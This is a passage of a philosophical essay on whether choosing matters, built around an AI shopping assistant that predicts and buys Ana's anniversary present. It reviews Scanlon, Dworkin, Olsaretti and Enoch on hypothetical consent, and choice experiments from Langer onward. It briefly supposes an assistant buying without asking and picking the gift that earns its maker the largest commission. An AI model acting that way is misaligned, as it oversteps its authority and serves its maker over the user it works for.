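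Symbolic value depends on custom, so it mostly disappears if everyone uses predictors. Scanlon similarly argued that paternalistic laws are easier to defend when nearly everyone tends to make the mistake they address, because the argument for them then doesn't treat any group as inferior. Custom could even reverse the value. If assistants bought almost all presents, people might think that someone who still went to the shops couldn't use the software.

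Officials who thought people were incompetent would hardly build a predictor that copies their choices, mistakes included. If nobody were allowed to switch it off, it might still seem to insult everybody, but a more accurate complaint would be that the officials respect everyone's judgement and see no need for anyone to use it. That complaint returns to the question of whether exercising one's judgement has value of its own, and isn't about standing or competence.

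### Having a choice and making one

Scanlon developed his account of these values mainly to explain when people can complain about what happens to them, a topic he calls "substantive responsibility" in *Morality and Responsibility* (2025). He thinks that having a choice is often enough to rule out a complaint. For example, his gym might warn him that it is closing and will give away anything still in the lockers after 1 April. If he forgets to collect his tennis racquet, he can't complain, even though he never decided to give it up, because the gym gave him a fair chance to keep it.

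The opposing "forfeiture" view holds that people may have to bear a burden because they actually chose it. In *Scanlon on Responsibility and the Value of Choice* (2013), Olsaretti argued that Scanlon's account can justify only some of our judgements about responsibility. If he extended it to cover the rest, she thought, it might no longer differ from a plausible version of the forfeiture view.

That dispute is about burdens, but it reveals an ambiguity that matters for presents. "The value of choice" can mean the value of having a choice or of making one. On Walker's account, Ana gets the symbolic value just by having the option to shop, but she gets the full representative value only if she uses it. If she leaves the assistant on every year, always meaning to choose the next present herself, she keeps her standing as someone who could choose, but her husband keeps receiving presents she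 didn't think about. Laws and settings that protect her right to switch the assistant off protect the symbolic value, but they can't supply the representative value.

### Is it only a feeling or a message?

We can test whether representative value is just the warm feeling people get from having chosen by giving Ana the feeling without the choice. After a hectic week, she finds a receipt that the assistant has timed to her lunch break. She comes to believe that she picked the bowl herself, and is as pleased as if she had. If only the feeling mattered, she would lack nothing. But if she discovered the truth, she would surely think that she had been pleased about something that didn't happen.

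This shows what the feeling is about but doesn't prove she is right to care. Experimenters can measure how attached people are to choosing, but people can be attached to things that don't matter. Scanlon claims that people "reasonably attach intrinsic significance" to having outcomes depend on their choices, but he supports the claim largely with examples. Someone who feels no pull towards choosing the anniversary present will find little else in the 1986 lecture to change their mind.

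Another sceptic might say that choosing a present matters only because it sends a message. If so, a secret substitution should make no difference, because Ana's husband gets the same message when he unwraps the bowl as he would if she had chosen it. But part of that message is false, because he believes she took trouble over his present and she didn't. If he would mind finding out, he cares about the trouble she took and not only about a sign of it. The message theory also can't explain why someone who lives alone and never has visitors might want to choose their own pictures.

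The message theory is much better as an account of symbolic value. If Ana keeps her assistant secret, everyone will think that she buys her own presents, and nobody will consider her incompetent. Using the assistant can then affect only what she thinks of herself.

The case is hardest for Scanlon if Ana's husband knows about the assistant and doesn't mind, because he then has no false belief and isn't disappointed. If something is still missing, it must be missing for Ana, who wanted to think about him and find the bowl herself, though she might not mind either.

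### People who would rather not choose

Some people dread buying presents and would gladly stop. Scanlon's account allows for this. The "fully individualized value" of a choice, as he calls it, depends on how much it matters to a particular person which option they get, how important it is to them to decide for themselves, and how well they would choose. For Ana's brother, who hates shops and whose wife is indifferent to presents, that value may be close to zero or negative.

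For Scanlon, though, the individualised value of a choice is what a person *should* assign to it in advance, given their own values and tendencies, not whatever they think it is worth. Ana's brother could get this wrong. He might hand over all his present-buying without a second thought and realise years later that he had stopped noticing what his wife likes, something he cares about very much.

When we argue about laws and institutions, we can't examine everyone in this way, so we use what Scanlon calls "normalized" values, which are rough estimates of the value of whole categories of choice. For example, we assume that choosing what you wear and whom you live with is very important, and that choosing what other people wear is much less important, even though some people would disagree. A company deciding which purchases its assistant may make without asking would need similar estimates.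 It could reasonably start by letting the assistant buy toilet paper without asking, but not anniversary presents.

In the 1998 book, according to Voorhoeve, Scanlon appeals instead to "generic" reasons, which people have because of their general characteristics. One of his grounds is that it would be costly to find out about everyone's circumstances. Voorhoeve objects with a version of Scanlon's example, in which a town has to move hazardous material. The officials know that if they send everyone a standard warning, almost everyone will stay indoors, but one person will become curious, go to look and ruin her lungs. Scanlon thinks the warning gave her something valuable, because people in general have reason to want it. Voorhoeve replies that the officials can't count the warning as a benefit to her, because they already know that one person will react like this, even if they don't know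 who.

Both are considering only instrumental value here, but Voorhoeve's objection is even stronger when a perfect predictor is available. Ana's assistant can predict how she would respond without extra effort, so it doesn't need to rely on generalizations about shoppers. If choosing her own toilet paper does nothing for her, the fact that most people benefit from choosing theirs doesn't answer the objection.

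The assistant could use the same knowledge to buy everything except what she would want to choose herself. It would do this badly if it only counted how often she had done the shopping herself, because someone who rushes through choosing every present may still be right, by her own values, to think she should have taken longer.

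## Endorsing an option you did not choose (1989–2017)

Ana gets a message that the blue bowl is on its way, looks at the picture and thinks it is exactly right. She didn't choose the bowl but she endorses it, and perhaps that is all she needs. Nobody chooses their native language, and plenty of people drift into careers they end up loving. Few of them feel they would be better off if they had chosen these things themselves.

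### Dworkin's claim and its critics

In 1989 the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that nothing can improve a person's life unless that person endorses it. He rejected the "additive" view, on which good things improve a life even without endorsement, and endorsement improves it further. Suppose friendship adds 10 points to a life, and endorsing it would add another 3. On the additive view, a misanthrope with friends gains 10 points, or 13 if he endorses the friendships. On Dworkin's view, he gains 10 if he endorses them and nothing otherwise.

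Dworkin was arguing against paternalism. If a state makes an atheist go to church for the good of his soul, and he thinks it worthless, his life is no better for it, even if religion is good. But choosing plays no part in either calculation. The misanthrope gains the same 10 whether he sought out his friends or they moved in next door. If Dworkin's account is complete, Ana loses nothing when the assistant hands her the bowl, as long as she approves of it.

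*Hybrid wellbeing and the value of freedom* (Intropi 2025) cites several critics of views like Dworkin's. Richard Arneson thinks that what is good for people doesn't depend on their attitudes at all, and T. M. Wilkinson denies that endorsement is always necessary. Their doubts are understandable. If a nurse who has spent thirty years saving lives decides during a long depression that it was all worthless, Dworkin's view implies that those years did her no good.

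Wilkinson also argued that Dworkin's claim gives no sensible answer when people change their minds. Suppose a monk values the monastery for forty years and loses his faith in his last week. If only his latest view counts, that week removes the value of all forty years. If his view in each year counts only for that year, later approval can never add value to earlier years. Dworkin needed later approval to do this, since he thought parents may make a child practise music partly because the child will probably be glad of it later.

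The nurse example is a problem for the claim that endorsement is *necessary*. Ana has endorsed the bowl, so her case depends on whether endorsement is *enough* and whether its timing matters.

### Force and the freedom to refuse

Olsaretti (2005) accepts that a life goes well when a person has valuable things and endorses them, but she thinks endorsement usually depends on choice, because people seldom endorse what others force on them. By her definition, someone is forced to do something when they do it because they have no acceptable alternative.

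Intropi describes a flight attendant who exercises every week because the airline will take her off flights if she gains weight. Without the rule, she would exercise a little less, but she would do it for her own sake and fully endorse doing so. The rule makes her exercise more but may leave her with less of the benefit Olsaretti has in mind. Olsaretti concludes that people need the freedom to forgo good things as well as to have them. She offers this in answer to Cohen's charge that Sen's account of well-being is too athletic. On her view, freedom matters because endorsement tends to go with it, and that can be true even if people also benefit from things they did nothing to bring about.

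The link between force and endorsement is empirical, and Olsaretti allows for exceptions. Someone forced to eat properly may still be content to be well nourished. Ana could be an exception too. Nobody threatens her in Substituted, and an assistant that can forecast her choices can presumably also forecast whether she will resent being handed a present, and could leave the shopping to her if so. When she would not resent it, Olsaretti's argument gives her no reason to prefer choosing.

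Olsaretti also argues that we can see what people have, but can't be sure they endorse it unless we know they had acceptable alternatives. Intropi adds that a liberal state shouldn't pry into its citizens' attitudes, so giving them alternatives is a less intrusive way to find out whether they endorse what they have. The assistant doesn't need this evidence, since it has been reading Ana's messages for years, but her husband might. If he knows that she could have sent the bowl back and didn't, he has some reason to think she likes it.

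### Before, during and after

| When Ana approves | What she approves of | What her approval can change |
|---|---|---|
| Before the purchase | a kind of present, or letting the assistant buy one | whether the assistant goes ahead at all |
| During it (Proposed) | the bowl on her screen | whether the assistant buys the bowl |
| Afterwards (Substituted) | a bowl that she already owns | whether she keeps it, and how she feels about it |

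Approval given in advance tends to be vague. Ana may be happy for the assistant to get "something he'll like" without having a bowl in mind, in which case she has approved of buying him a present but not of the bowl itself.

Approval afterwards is more specific, but it comes too late to explain why the assistant bought the bowl. A *forecast* of Ana's approval could explain it, though it is much easier to forecast that she will be glad of a present than to forecast which one she would choose. If she would be glad of nine of the twelve, an assistant that aims only at her approval can buy any of the nine, including the one that earns the assistant's maker the largest commission, and she will never complain. She may also approve partly because she now has the bowl, since experiments have found that people will defend options they did not choose.

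Later approval can do more if what is approved is still going on. In *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, the philosopher David Enoch (2020) describes people who are passive participants in their own life stories. One of them stumbles into a career without choosing it, "not even in the retroactive, endorsing kind of way". This implies that endorsing a career later can be a way of choosing it, which seems right. Someone who fell into accountancy at 22 and embraces it at 30 still has decades of work ahead that she can do by choice. Ana's bowl was selected before she heard about it, so she can be glad of the selection but can't take part in it.

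### What a click settles

In Proposed, Ana approves early enough to make a difference. Whether her approval makes her the author of the selection depends on what she would have done if the assistant had offered her something else.

Suppose she would have confirmed only the bowl. If the assistant had started with another gift, such as the lamp or the chess set, she would have declined each one until it offered the bowl. Her "yes" therefore amounts to a choice from all twelve, though she did little shopping. Now suppose she would have confirmed any of the nine presents she would be glad of. Her click then rules out three gifts, and the assistant's selection explains why she has the bowl and not one of the other eight. If she would have confirmed anything under fifty pounds, her click does little more than remove an objection, as it probably does when most people buy toilet paper.

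A perfect assistant always offers the bowl, so Ana always says yes, and her record looks the same in all three cases. Even Ana may not know which case she is in. The maker could find out by occasionally offering her something she wouldn't have chosen and seeing whether she notices.

However carefully someone decides whether to click on a suggested gift, the assistant still gets the credit for thinking of it. Similarly, an editor who accepts one poem in a thousand may have superb judgement, but the poet gets the credit for writing the poem.

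A click can be effective even when the person clicking has no real possibility of refusing. Suppose that, unknown to Ana, the "Decline" button is faulty. In one version, her pressing "Confirm" places the order, but if she had pressed "Decline", the assistant would have placed it anyway. The assistant is then an unused back-up, like Frankfurt's Black, and the order still goes through because she clicked. In another version, the order goes out at noon whatever she presses, and her click has no more effect on it than her decision at the shop window did.

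A person doesn't seem to need a real alternative to endorse an option either, as long as she believes she has one. Intropi considers someone at a family Christmas gathering who thinks she can leave, although the doors are locked. Because she doesn't know about the lock, it won't spoil her attitude to the party. Intropi replies that people usually know whether they are free, and that a liberal state shouldn't deceive them about it. Both points are fair, but in making them Intropi concedes that the belief is what sustains the endorsement.

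Being able to refuse has more to do with permission. Enoch points out that if you hand your wallet to a threatening robber, even with a show of enthusiasm, the wallet doesn't become his. Ana's click isn't motivated by fear, so in the version where it places the order, her permission is probably genuine. The faulty button takes away her final say, because the assistant would have gone ahead even if she had objected.

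### "No consent at all"

In Substituted, Ana doesn't click, but she would have. *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (Enoch, 2017) is about whether a fact like that can justify anything. A doctor gives a blood transfusion to an unconscious patient who would have agreed to it. A passer-by restrains a stranger about to walk onto an unsafe bridge, because they share no language and there is no time to find an interpreter. In both cases, it seems to matter that the person would have consented, but there are two serious arguments that it can't.

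One argument holds that consent is a "normative power", an ability to change what people may or must do through an act such as agreeing. A power has no effect until somebody uses it, just as water that would have been here in other circumstances doesn't help you if you are thirsty. Enoch paraphrases Dworkin's famous remark about hypothetical contracts: hypothetical consent is "not a pale form of an actual consent; it is no consent at all."

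The other argument is that even where hypothetical consent seems to matter, something behind it is doing the work.

1. Suppose the doctor may give the transfusion because the patient would have consented.
2. The patient would have consented because of some underlying reasons, such as wanting to live and caring about her family.
3. If one thing holds because of a second, and the second because of a third, then the first holds because of the third.
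4. So the doctor may give the transfusion because the patient wants to live and cares about her family.
5. So the fact that she would have consented does no work in justifying the transfusion.

For Ana, this would mean that the reasons to buy the bowl are facts such as her husband's liking for blue, and that the forecast is only evidence of those reasons. Enoch compares this use of a hypothetical to asking what Jesus would do. A Christian can find the question helpful without thinking that an action is right *because* Jesus would have done it.

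Together, the arguments form a dilemma, which Enoch bases on a distinction by the philosopher Jeremy Waldron. Hypothetical consent might matter because it involves a person's will, or because it reveals her reasons. But the unconscious patient's will isn't involved; it only would have been. And if her reasons are what matter, we can appeal to them directly instead of to consent.

Enoch accepts the numbered argument up to step 4 but rejects step 5. He compares hypothetical consent to solubility in water, which may result from different physical structures in different substances. If a biological process depends only on whether a substance dissolves, the substance's solubility explains more than its particular structure would. Similarly, the patient might have consented out of fear of death, love of life, blind obedience to doctors or a wish to finish her philosophy paper. The doctor doesn't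 need to know which. In each case she would have said yes, and that may be what makes the transfusion permissible.

This helps the assistant's case, because it could be right about the bowl without knowing whether Ana would have bought it out of tenderness or because she was running late. But Enoch's reply shows only that hypothetical consent could still matter. To show that it can ever replace actual consent, he asks why we want actual consent. We want water, for example, because it quenches thirst, and hypothetical water can't do that. But if actual consent serves several purposes, hypothetical consent might serve some of them.

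### Two patients who would have refused

Enoch imagines two unconscious patients who need a transfusion. One is a Christian Scientist with a deep religious commitment to refusing blood. The other is terrified of needles. Both would have refused if awake. Enoch thinks the doctor may treat the patient who fears needles. He isn't sure about the Christian Scientist, but is confident that treating her is at least more troubling.

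Both patients would have said the same thing, so what they would have said can't explain the difference. What they would have said if they were rational can't explain it either, since we can suppose that rationality would have rid one of her religion and the other of his fear. Their feelings afterwards also don't explain it. Enoch thinks the difference would remain even if the Christian Scientist were quite happy about the transfusion.

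Enoch explains the difference by depth. The Christian Scientist identifies with her refusal, in that she wants to have this desire and to act on it, whereas the anxious patient would probably be glad to get rid of his fear. (Enoch borrows this idea of desires about one's own desires from Frankfurt's other work.) The doctor's main problem disappears if the anxious patient passes out, since his fear was only an obstacle, but a main problem remains if the Christian Scientist does, because a transfusion would go against something central to who she is.

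These patients pose a problem for any predictor of choices, including the kind that researchers have proposed for hospitals. Even a perfect predictor would forecast two refusals without showing the doctor that they differ. It would do no better with another of Enoch's patients, a Christian Scientist who is just as devout but weak-willed, and who would have begged for the blood when death came close. His commitments count against the transfusion, even though he would have chosen it. Enoch says he doesn't know which should take priority and suggests that both may matter.

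Ana's assistant also copies her weaknesses. If she would have bought a showy present to impress her sister-in-law, against everything she believes about presents, the assistant buys one too. Her life therefore stays only as close to her deep commitments as it would if she made the choices herself.

### Non-alienation and the last word

Enoch concludes that people want two different things when they want autonomy. They want non-alienation, which means living in line with their deep commitments, and sovereignty, which means having the final say.

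He illustrates sovereignty with an example about salt. His daughter worries about his health and sometimes holds on to the salt at dinner when he asks for it. An unsalted dinner doesn't threaten any of his deep commitments, but it is his body and his dinner. If he insists and she still refuses, she offends against his autonomy. She couldn't defend her refusal by saying that he would have decided differently in other conditions, because he has actually decided, and the decision was his to make.

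Hypothetical consent can therefore sometimes serve non-alienation, but never sovereignty. A perfect predictor could arrange Ana's whole life to suit her commitments without ever giving her the final say. Enoch gives the political example of a dictatorship whose policies fit the deep commitments of everyone it governs. The fit counts in the dictatorship's favour, but the people it governs still don't have the final say.

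The salt example doesn't quite match Ana's, though, because the daughter overrides a decision and the assistant anticipates one. Suppose instead that the daughter sees her father is about to ask for the salt and passes it to him. He has little reason to feel slighted, since he can decline it. But if she sprinkles on exactly the amount he would have used, he can't remove it, and he could fairly say that she should have asked, even if the dinner is perfect. Substituted resembles the sprinkling if the shop doesn't take returns, and the passing if Ana has an hour to cancel. That hour gives her the final decision, but she still didn't select the bowl.

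### When the assistant could simply ask

Enoch thinks that sovereignty stops being relevant in the same way when a patient is unconscious. While the patient who fears needles is awake and saying no, treating him is a problem even though his fear is shallow, because the doctor would be taking the final say from him. Once he is unconscious, he can't have the final say, so the doctor doesn't take it from him by going ahead. But Ana is at her desk with her phone in her pocket and could answer in five seconds, so the assistant can't justify relying on hypothetical consent the way a doctor can in an emergency.

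How much this matters varies greatly from case to case. Tom Dougherty suggested to Enoch the case of gently touching a sleeping passenger to wake them at the last stop. It seems fine to assume that the passenger would agree, perhaps because the assumption is just good evidence of what they want. Sex is at the other extreme. Enoch says that if someone refuses, nothing about what they would have agreed to in other conditions can make it permissible, because having the final say over one's own participation is so important.

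An example from the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil falls in between. An absent colleague would gladly lend you a book if you asked, but would resent your borrowing it without asking. Predicting that he would say yes does not address this objection. Enoch suggests that in such cases we might ask what an ideal adviser would want for the person as he actually is, and the adviser could reasonably want you to leave the book alone until he has agreed.

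The assistant can forecast whether Ana would choose the bowl and whether she would mind if it bought the bowl without asking. If she would mind, it has a reason to ask, even though it knows the answer. If she wouldn't, then strictly speaking she still hasn't had the final say, but she seems to have little to complain about. Enoch also stresses that hypothetical consent can make an act less wrong without making it permissible. An assistant that buys the right bowl without permission wrongs Ana less than one that spends the same money on a lamp she dislikes.

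Enoch leaves open the possibility that sovereignty matters only because people who have the final say usually end up living in line with their commitments. In that case, a perfect predictor removes Ana's reason for wanting the final say. The salt example suggests that sovereignty matters for another reason, because no deep commitment is at stake. But someone could reply that people who get their way over salt are also more likely to get their way over things that matter more. Enoch put the question off in 2017 and again in 2020, then returned to the two values in *Autonomy as Non-alienation, Autonomy as Sovereignty, and Politics* (2022).

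### Acts that count only if someone performs them

Enoch's point about normative powers matters however these questions are settled. Some results exist only because a particular person performed a particular act. An AI that acts in that person's place can't produce the same result, however accurate its forecast, even if the result is defined narrowly to exclude how it came about.

Promising is a clear case. Suppose the assistant correctly forecasts that Ana would promise to meet a colleague for lunch, and puts the lunch in both their calendars. They both turn up, as they would have if she had promised. But if Ana had skipped the lunch for a better offer, she would have broken no promise, because she hadn't made one. A promise creates a duty, and the duties people owe each other are part of the outcome. Consent releases someone from a duty, so a surgeon who perfectly forecasts that Ana would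 sign a consent form still doesn't have her permission to operate.

People can delegate some of these acts. A company can authorise an agent to sign contracts, and the agent's signature then binds the company. But the agent's authority comes from something the company actually did, and a forecast that it *would* have authorised the agent is not enough. In contract law, if someone makes a deal in your name without authority, you can often ratify it afterwards, and the law then treats the deal as yours from the start. Endorsing the deal can replace choosing it beforehand, but only because ratifying is itself an act you have to perform.

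Apologies are harder to delegate. The assistant might send Ana's sister an apology in exactly the words Ana would have used, and the sister might forgive her. It is to Ana's credit that she would have apologised, but she hasn't yet admitted doing anything wrong and may not have thought about the quarrel all week. If she later reads the message and tells her sister she means every word, she apologises then.

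If officials correctly forecast every ballot in an election and skipped the vote, the same candidate would take office by the same margin. But the voters wouldn't have elected her, and she couldn't claim that they had given her the job. Replacing an election with a forecast is therefore worse than replacing the sisters' vote on a present for their mother, which mainly serves to find something that most of them like.

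Even the blue bowl involves acts of this kind. The shop may keep Ana's money only if she agreed to the sale, either at the time or through a general permission she gave when setting up the assistant. And the bowl becomes a present from Ana only if she gives it. She can do that in all four arrangements, including Lucky match, by handing her husband the parcel on the morning of their anniversary. She has to give the present herself, but someone else can select it, such as a friend she sends to the shops. If the assistant has the bowl delivered straight to her husband without her knowledge, with a card in her name, she hasn't yet given him anything, even though he has the bowl she would have given him.

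## Experiments on choosing a thing and being given the same thing (1975–2026)

Ana has to give the bowl herself, but she can let someone else select it. Psychologists have studied whether people mind this for about fifty years by comparing people who choose with people who don't. Their main tool is the "yoked" design, in which one person chooses and the experimenter gives a partner the same thing. If Ana takes the bowl, her partner Ben gets a bowl too. Choosers and partners end up with the same collection of things, so a better collection can't be the reason if the choosers are happier.

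But the choosers could be rating their objects higher because the objects suit them. Ben receives what Ana chose, whether or not he would have chosen it. Suppose half the participants prefer the bowl and half the lamp, and everyone rates their favourite 8 and the other object 5. The choosers average 8. Half of the partners happen to get their favourite, so the partners average 6.5. The gap is 1.5 points, even though nobody in this example values choosing itself.

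In a direct test, the experimenter would predict what each person would choose, then let half of them choose and give the others what they were predicted to choose. Two easier methods approximate this. One is to offer options that give people no reason to prefer one over another, so that nobody can be given the wrong one. The other is to ask the people who didn't choose what they would have chosen.

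### Lottery tickets and chocolates

In 1975 the psychologist Ellen Langer reported an experiment in which office workers paid a dollar each for lottery tickets, which were cards with pictures of football players. Clark and Wohl (2021) describe the procedure in *Langer's Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling*. Twenty-seven workers chose a card, and 26 were given a card matching one a chooser had picked. Just before the draw, the experimenter offered to buy the tickets back. On average, the choosers wanted $8.67 and the others wanted $1.96.

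Langer thought choosing had given the workers an "illusion of control" that made them feel more likely to win. If she was right, they mistakenly valued their choice as a means to winning, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether choosing is valuable in itself.

Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021), in *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?*, doubt that there was any such illusion. The choosers may have picked players they liked, which is the problem of fit again, or they may have expected to regret selling a ticket they had picked if it won. The team ran 17 experiments with 10,825 participants and published their analysis plans in advance. In the first seven, people either chose their lottery numbers or colours or received them at random, and choosing made no detectable difference to their confidence or how much they bet.

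A small difference did appear when a prize lay in one of several identical boxes and people estimated their chances of winning. With three boxes, choosers gave their own box an average chance of 35.6%, and non-choosers gave theirs 32.1%. But about three quarters of the participants rated their box no better or worse than chance. The difference came from a minority who thought one box was luckier and took it if they were allowed to choose. Clark and Wohl accept that choosing itself changes very little, but point out that real lottery players also pick birthdays and other numbers that already seem special to them.

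One of the experiments by Klusowski and colleagues is closer to Ana's case, because people got the same thing whether or not they chose it. They put four identical-looking chocolates in front of each of 301 people and said the flavours might differ, but all four were the same plain dark chocolate. Some people chose one and others received one at random. After eating it, the choosers rated their satisfaction at 7.11 out of 9 and the others rated theirs at 7.00. That gap could easily be chance, so choosing seems to have added little or nothing.

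The chocolates looked identical, so people had no basis for preferring one, just as Ana would have none between two bowls from the same kiln. Even someone who thinks choosing matters because it expresses a person's taste would expect it to add nothing here, so the result doesn't show that Ana has nothing to lose.

The team also asked people to imagine choosing from a box of chocolates or getting one at random. When the chocolates had no labels, choosers and non-choosers expected to enjoy theirs about equally (6.37 and 6.19). When labels gave the flavours, choosers expected to enjoy theirs more (7.84 against 6.04). Most of that gap presumably comes from getting a flavour you like, which a perfect predictor could also provide. The experiment would have needed another group, who expected to receive the flavour they would have picked, to test whether any of the gap comes from choosing.

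Experiments that compare choosing a thing with being given it have a general difficulty. If the options are alike, people have no preference to express by choosing, and if the options differ, people who don't choose often get one they wouldn't have chosen.

### Puzzles, anagrams and mothers

In *On the Importance of Self-Determination for Intrinsically-Motivated Behavior* (1978), Zuckerman, Porac and Lathin used a yoked design with puzzles. One member of each pair chose which puzzles to work on and how long to spend on each. The other had to do the same puzzles for the same lengths of time. The choosers were more intrinsically motivated, meaning they were keener on the activity for its own sake.

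The partners may have been less keen because they were working through somebody else's favourite puzzles on somebody else's timetable. But even if the choosing itself made the difference, it produced motivation, which is a further effect of choosing, like the things Ana might have learned in the shop. Motivation could be a very good reason to let people choose their own work, hobbies or courses, where they have to keep going afterwards, but it is a weaker reason to let Ana choose a bowl, because once she has it she only has to wrap it.

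The effect also depends on who chooses in the person's place. Iyengar and Lepper (1999), in *Rethinking the Value of Choice*, compared Anglo American and Asian American children. In one experiment, which Ethan Zuckerman describes in his notes on a talk by Iyengar, children in San Francisco's Japantown solved anagrams with marker pens. Some chose their own anagrams and pens, while others had them chosen by the experimenter or by their mother. The Anglo American children did best when they chose for themselves, and across the paper's two studies they were less motivated when an authority figure or another child chose for them. The Asian American children were most motivated when someone they trusted had chosen for them.

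Hernandez and Iyengar, in *What Drives Whom?*, suggest that people from cultures that stress independence see agency as coming from the individual, while people from cultures that stress interdependence see it more as belonging to a group. A child from an interdependent culture might feel that her mother's selection was partly her own. There are more ordinary explanations too. A mother probably knows which anagrams her child will enjoy, and a child may want to do well at something because her mother picked it.

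Either way, the result is evidence against the idea that everyone loses something whenever another person chooses for them. It doesn't show how people would react to Ana's assistant, which can predict her choices at least as well as her mother can but won't be proud of her.

### When choosing makes things worse

In *Tragic Choices*, Botti, Orfali and Iyengar (2009) analysed 19 interviews about newborn babies who had died after a decision to limit life support. The parents had made that decision in the nine American cases, and doctors had made it in the ten French cases. The American parents seemed to be coping less well than the French parents. They often spoke of guilt, and one mother said she felt she had "played a part in an execution", whereas none of the French parents expressed guilt.

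But the hospitals also differed in other ways. American parents dealt with more changes of staff, and French doctors tended to tell parents less about the alternatives. So the researchers also ran three experiments with students at Cornell University, who imagined that they were the parents of Julie, a premature baby on a ventilator. If treatment continued, Julie had a 40% chance of dying or surviving with crippling brain damage. If it stopped, she would certainly die.

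In the first experiment, with 177 students, some decided for themselves whether to stop treatment, and most chose to stop. Others read that the doctors had explained both options and then made the decision to stop themselves. On a scale from 1 to 9, students who had chosen to stop rated their negative feelings at 7.35, compared with 6.61 when the doctors had decided. The choosers felt worse even though they were more confident that the decision was the best one. A third group, who read that the doctors had stopped treatment without mentioning an alternative, felt as bad as the choosers (7.53). Being spared the choice therefore seems to have helped only when students knew there had been one.

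The second experiment comes closest to Ana's puzzle. It involved 146 students, and this time the doctors always continued the treatment. Afterwards, the researchers asked the students who hadn't made the decision what they would have done. Fifteen said they would also have continued, so they got what they would have chosen without choosing it. The table gives the number of students in each group and how much they liked having to make the decision, or not having to, on a scale from 1 to 9.

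| What the student wanted | Student decided | Doctors decided to continue |
|---|---|---|
| To continue treatment | 1.62 (34 students) | 4.93 (15 students) |
| To stop treatment | 1.79 (77 students) | 3.30 (20 students) |

The top row compares students who got the same result. Those who decided to continue hated having to decide, while those who were given that result were fairly content not to have decided. Students who hadn't chosen also had milder negative feelings overall (6.25 against 6.97). The researchers found no sign that this difference depended on whether the doctors had done what the student wanted, though the groups were small.

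Two things complicate this result. The doctors in the story followed their own judgement, so these fifteen students were in the Lucky match case, with a doctor in place of the stranger. The students also said what they would have chosen only after reading what the doctors had done. About 43% of the non-choosers said they would have continued, compared with 31% of the students who had to decide. That difference could be due to chance, but a few students may have adopted the doctors' decision as their own.

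The students who hadn't chosen wanted to swap places more than the choosers did (5.94 against 3.18). The non-choosers seem to have been relieved not to decide but also to have felt that the decision should have been theirs.

Botti and colleagues think that choosers felt worse because they saw themselves as the cause of the outcome. They tested this in their third experiment, with 145 students, by having the doctors add that, in their opinion, nothing could be done except stop. Choosers and non-choosers felt about equally bad when the doctors said this (6.81 and 6.89), but choosers again felt worse when they didn't (7.42 against 6.40).

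If this explanation is right, a sense of authorship makes good results feel better and bad results feel worse. That fits the cases where Scanlon would rather not choose, and it suggests that people might want an assistant for the decisions they dread and resent one for the decisions they enjoy. But these findings are about how people feel, and mostly about how students think they would feel. A parent could reasonably believe that she ought to make a decision like this one herself, even knowing that it will hurt her more.

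### The price of keeping a choice

Economists have tried to measure how much people will give up to decide for themselves. Someone may turn down a good adviser because she thinks she will do better alone or dislikes the risk the adviser takes, rather than because she enjoys choosing. Experimenters therefore have to separate the value of choosing from the value of the expected outcome.

Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, developed a method for measuring whether people value the right to decide beyond its instrumental benefit. They treat keeping a decision and handing it over as two gambles over money. The experimenter first finds the terms on which a participant is indifferent between the two, then asks her to value both gambles with no decision attached. If she now prefers the gamble that went with handing over, she must have valued the right to decide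 for its own sake. The large majority of participants did. Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2026) use a similar idea in the appendix to *Choosing (not) to Choose*. They start by holding fixed who decides, so that a person's answers depend only on how she weighs money and risk.

Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot (2017), in *The intrinsic value of choice*, used a simpler task, with computer algorithms as advisers. On each trial, a participant saw two abstract shapes, one of which was worth £10. No rule predicted which one, so everyone was right half the time. After 120 practice trials, participants could keep choosing or let an algorithm choose. They saw the algorithm's accuracy and its fee, which they paid only if it picked the correct shape.

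Suppose a participant called Maya sees an algorithm that is right 90% of the time and charges £2.

1. If Maya chooses, she can expect 50% of £10, which is £5.
2. If the algorithm chooses, she can expect 90% of £8, which is £7.20.
3. By keeping the choice, she gives up £2.20.
4. But suppose Maya thinks she is right 57% of the time. She then expects £5.70 from choosing, so 70p of the £2.20 is due to overconfidence.
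5. The other £1.50 is money she knowingly gives up in order to choose.

One refusal shows only that choosing is worth at least £1.50 to Maya. To find the exact figure, the experimenter varies the accuracy and the charge until she is equally likely to hand over or keep the choice. On average, the 50 people in the analysis reached that point when the algorithm's choice was worth £8.15. The "control premium" was therefore £3.15, or £2.50 after adjusting for what people believed about their own accuracy. When the wrong shape cost £10 and the right one cost nothing, the premium was £4.18, or £3.53 after the same adjustment.

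(The paper's own example deducts the algorithm's charge even when the algorithm is wrong. If the full analysis did the same, it undervalued the algorithms, and the true premium in the trials with gains was slightly higher.)

Participants kept the choice on nearly half of the trials where they should have handed it over, and handed it over on only about 5% of the trials where they should have kept it. They had a good idea of how well they were delegating, which suggests they knew they were losing money. In an earlier experiment by Owens and colleagues, which Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues describe, people could bet on their own answer to a quiz question or on a partner's. Given their beliefs about who was more likely to be right, they should have bet on themselves 56.4% of the time, but they did so 64.9% of the time.

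The sums at stake were small, although these premiums look large. The experimenters paid each participant the average of ten trials, drawn at random from the 120 in which the participant could delegate. Sacrificing £2.20 on one trial therefore cost Maya about 2p in expected pay, and all of a typical participant's mistakes together cost about 70p. Anyone who handed over the choice also had to watch a message that the adviser was choosing. A mild preference for doing something over watching a screen would be enough to produce the result.

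The choice also seems to have expressed nothing about the participants, since guessing which of two shapes will pay doesn't involve taste or care for another person. Some participants may have enjoyed testing theories about the shapes, because the instructions invited them to look for rules. If people will pay to keep even this choice, they are probably paying for something other than what Ana wants from choosing her husband's present.

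Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020), in *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights*, tried to find out why people value control over decisions for its own sake. Their experiments in France and Japan separated the desires for independence from other people, for power, and for self-reliance. Participants in both countries valued control, and only self-reliance made a significant difference. Someone who wants to rely on herself would object to an AI choosing for her just as she would to a person, whereas someone who dislikes only being subject to another's will might accept an assistant that has no will of its own.

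### Wanting to choose and being right to

A price measures how much people want something, and people can be willing to pay for things that aren't worth having. If Langer's explanation was correct, her office workers asked an extra $6.71 for their tickets because of a mistake about probability.

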